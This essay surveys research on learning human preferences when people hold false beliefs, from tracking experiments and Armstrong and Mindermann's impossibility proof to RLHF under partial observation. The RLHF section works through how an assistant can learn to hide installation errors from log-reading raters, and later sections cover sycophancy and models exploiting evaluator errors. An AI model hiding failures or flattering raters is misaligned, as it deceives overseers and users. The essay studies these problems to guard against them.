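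*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) offers some reassurance. It simulated people who underestimated how often they would be knocked off course. The error in the inferred reward depended mainly on how much this false belief changed their behaviour, and was small when their behaviour barely changed. But a small error of belief can still have a large effect, as when the wheelchair user overestimates the speed by only 25% and ends up at a different door.

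### Testing the problem on people

All of this assumes that people's false beliefs affect the feedback they give. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that nobody had tested this for sequences of actions, so they ran a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates. The participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to fetch a cookie without falling off a cliff. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. They then chose between two routes, dragged a planned route into a better shape, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to replan.

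In the model that generated the routes, a step cost 1, the cookie was worth 10 and a fall cost 100. On slippery ground, each tile beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it. A step there cost about 33 on average, enough to justify a very long detour. A learner that assumed stable ground would not account for this risk, and might infer from the detour that the person preferred long routes.

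The analysis found that the instructions changed feedback by changing how risky people thought the ground was. This held for all three kinds of feedback, and for both grassy-looking and icy-looking maps. It supports the main assumption behind the belief-based methods, but the evidence is weaker for the step from belief to feedback. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so that step rests on a correlation, adjusted for people's earlier ratings and routes. Some people may also have taken a warning about slippery ground as a hint to choose the long route. To stop beliefs from drifting, the researchers never showed the elf moving, whereas people who watch a real robot would see some of their mistakes.

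### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Except for the attempts to learn planning errors, these methods assume that people plan well or nearly well given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the reward and the planner from it. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

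An observer that assumes nothing about how a person plans cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward some planner would produce the observed behaviour. A wheelchair user who pushes the joystick for 5 seconds might want nothing and be acting out of habit. They might care only about pushing it for 5 seconds and be good at getting what they want. Or they might hate pushing it for 5 seconds and always choose what they like least. Whatever the observer does to help, there is some reward under which its regret, the value lost by not acting in the best way, is at least half the largest possible.

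When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three strange explanations of the wheelchair trip need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest possible. A true account would probably be longer, because it would have to give the size of every bias. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing irrelevant high numbers, and the account would have to include that this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

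Choosing the simplest explanation also does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and replacing a good planner with one that does as badly as possible leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program about a line longer.

The proof depends on the programming language being a reasonable one, and the claim that the true account is complicated has been argued for but not proved. But I think the central point stands, and it applies to every fit in the earlier sections. An agent that loved being far from the blob and always chose the action it liked least would move the cursor exactly as the subjective actor does, so no score computed from the recording could reject it. Researchers leave it out because it is absurd, which is a judgement about people that they bring to the data.

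Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements *normative assumptions*, and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. If someone is told to follow a blob, hardly anyone would dispute the assumption that they are trying to. Reddy and colleagues' method makes the same assumption about its known tasks. Normative assumptions become contentious when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

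### Raters who see only part of the work

Developers train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare outputs, a program fits a reward to their choices, and the model learns to earn that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when the raters don't see everything the model did. In their example, an AI assistant has to install software, and the rater reads only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention the software, the assistant might have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

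Suppose, for illustration, that a rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure half the time.

| What happened | True value | Log | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 5 | Success | 5 |
| Failed, error shown | −5 | Error | −5 |
| Failed, error hidden | −6 | Silent | −3 |
| Not attempted | 0 | Silent | −3 |

If installation succeeds 60% of the time, trying with errors shown is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 0.6. But hiding errors looks to the rater as if it is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. A model trained on this rater's choices will therefore learn to hide errors, unless the rater believes that more than five in six silent logs come from failed installations.

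If raters are too suspicious, the assistant may produce long logs that nobody wants, just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if what raters see is fully determined by what happened, and training leads to a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must either make raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy or give up real value to stop them underestimating it. They also cite experiments from 2024 in which training on partial views, or with hurried evaluators, produced deceptive behaviour.

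Correcting for the rater's beliefs is the obvious remedy, and it is inverse rational control in another setting. Write *G* for the true value of each possible course of events, *B* for the probabilities the rater gives them after seeing an observation *o*, and β for how consistently the rater chooses the option that seems better. The rater prefers *o* to *o*′ with probability

$$P(o\succ o')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[(BG)(o)-(BG)(o')\right]}}$$

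A rater's feedback depends on their beliefs and values only through the product *BG*, much as a single decision depends on the product of a prior and a loss. A rater who values a hidden failure at −6 and suspects one in half of the logs that show no error gives the same feedback as a rater who values it at about −3.3 and suspects one in 90% of them. Showing raters some complete records would separate the two, because when a rater knows that the assistant hid an error, their feedback depends only on how much they mind.

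Even perfect knowledge of a rater's beliefs may not be enough to infer their values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the rater's choices determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward that greatly overvalues success with errors hidden, and undervalues it otherwise, fits the feedback perfectly. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that used the raters' known beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the same kind of ambiguity remained. They prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

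*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such belief models, including looser conditions under which an inexact model is good enough. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers the case where the learning system's model of the world is inexact. Its bound on the error in the learned reward has one term that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another proportional to the error in the beliefs the system computes from its model.

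False beliefs about facts can have a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour answers that affirm the user's stated view, the learned reward is higher for agreement, even when that view is false. Some of these raters may share the false view and think they are rewarding accuracy. The learned reward cannot be used to tell them apart from raters who like flattery.

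*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that an agent that copes well with changed conditions is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way if the evaluator's errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. Errors would follow such a pattern if the evaluator reasoned from a false model of the world. In training, the agent gets the most reward by predicting what the evaluator believes, whether or not it is true. A capable model can therefore exploit the same regular errors that let a researcher estimate a person's false belief.

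### What carries over from tracking and steering

In the sensorimotor experiments, the experimenter identified a subject's false belief by comparing it with the truth programmed into the task. Developers can make a similar comparison in some AI training. When an assistant installs software in a test environment, for example, the developer can record whether the installation failed and measure how far off a rater's guesses from the log are. This would be much harder for an essay or life advice.

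Repetition and separate measurements of noise should also be useful for learning preferences. In Lang and colleagues' formula, β absorbs all of a rater's inconsistency. A double-pass test, in which raters see some pairs twice, would help separate random error from stable mistakes. Questions with known answers, like the wheelchair user's drive to the mark, would then show what the stable mistakes are.

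Considering only a small set of possible beliefs helps here, as it did in tracking. A model could describe the rater of the logs with a single number, the suspected share of hidden failures. Where a simulator exists, an amortized policy like the one Kwon and colleagues trained for steering would, once trained, take little compute to predict how people with many different beliefs would act.

The joint posterior over goals and beliefs may be the most useful part of the method to borrow. After the first trip, it would give the bedroom and the study similar probabilities, so the chair could ask which one the user meant before driving there.

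### What does not carry over

A person's comparison of two answers gives a single choice, without the timing that helps separate one cause of behaviour from another in a tracking trial. Statements in words carry more information, but nobody has a likelihood for them as simple as the Gaussian used for the scatter of hand movements.

The time scale differs too. Someone tracking the blob who expects it to have momentum overshoots within seconds, and does so hundreds of times in a session. People choose a career or a pension only a few times, and the results may take decades to appear. Their beliefs also change while they wait, but the tracking models and Reddy and colleagues' method all treat beliefs as fixed.

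The tracking models also require the researcher to specify what the person has beliefs about, such as the positions of a target and a cursor. A rater reading a log of thousands of lines doesn't have a probability for every possible state of the computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling the rater's expectations about a few features that matter for the reward, but someone has to choose those features.

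The costs are the hardest part. Straub and colleagues needed only distance and effort to describe a person tracking a blob, and it was still unclear whether people might also like to stay ahead of it. No comparable list exists for what people want in general, and if a real preference is left off the list, the system treats it as a false belief. Suppose the wheelchair user wanted to go to the study all along, because a visitor was asleep in the bedroom. Software that had no information about the visitor, but had learned that its user misjudges the joystick, would take them past the study into the bedroom and wake the visitor.
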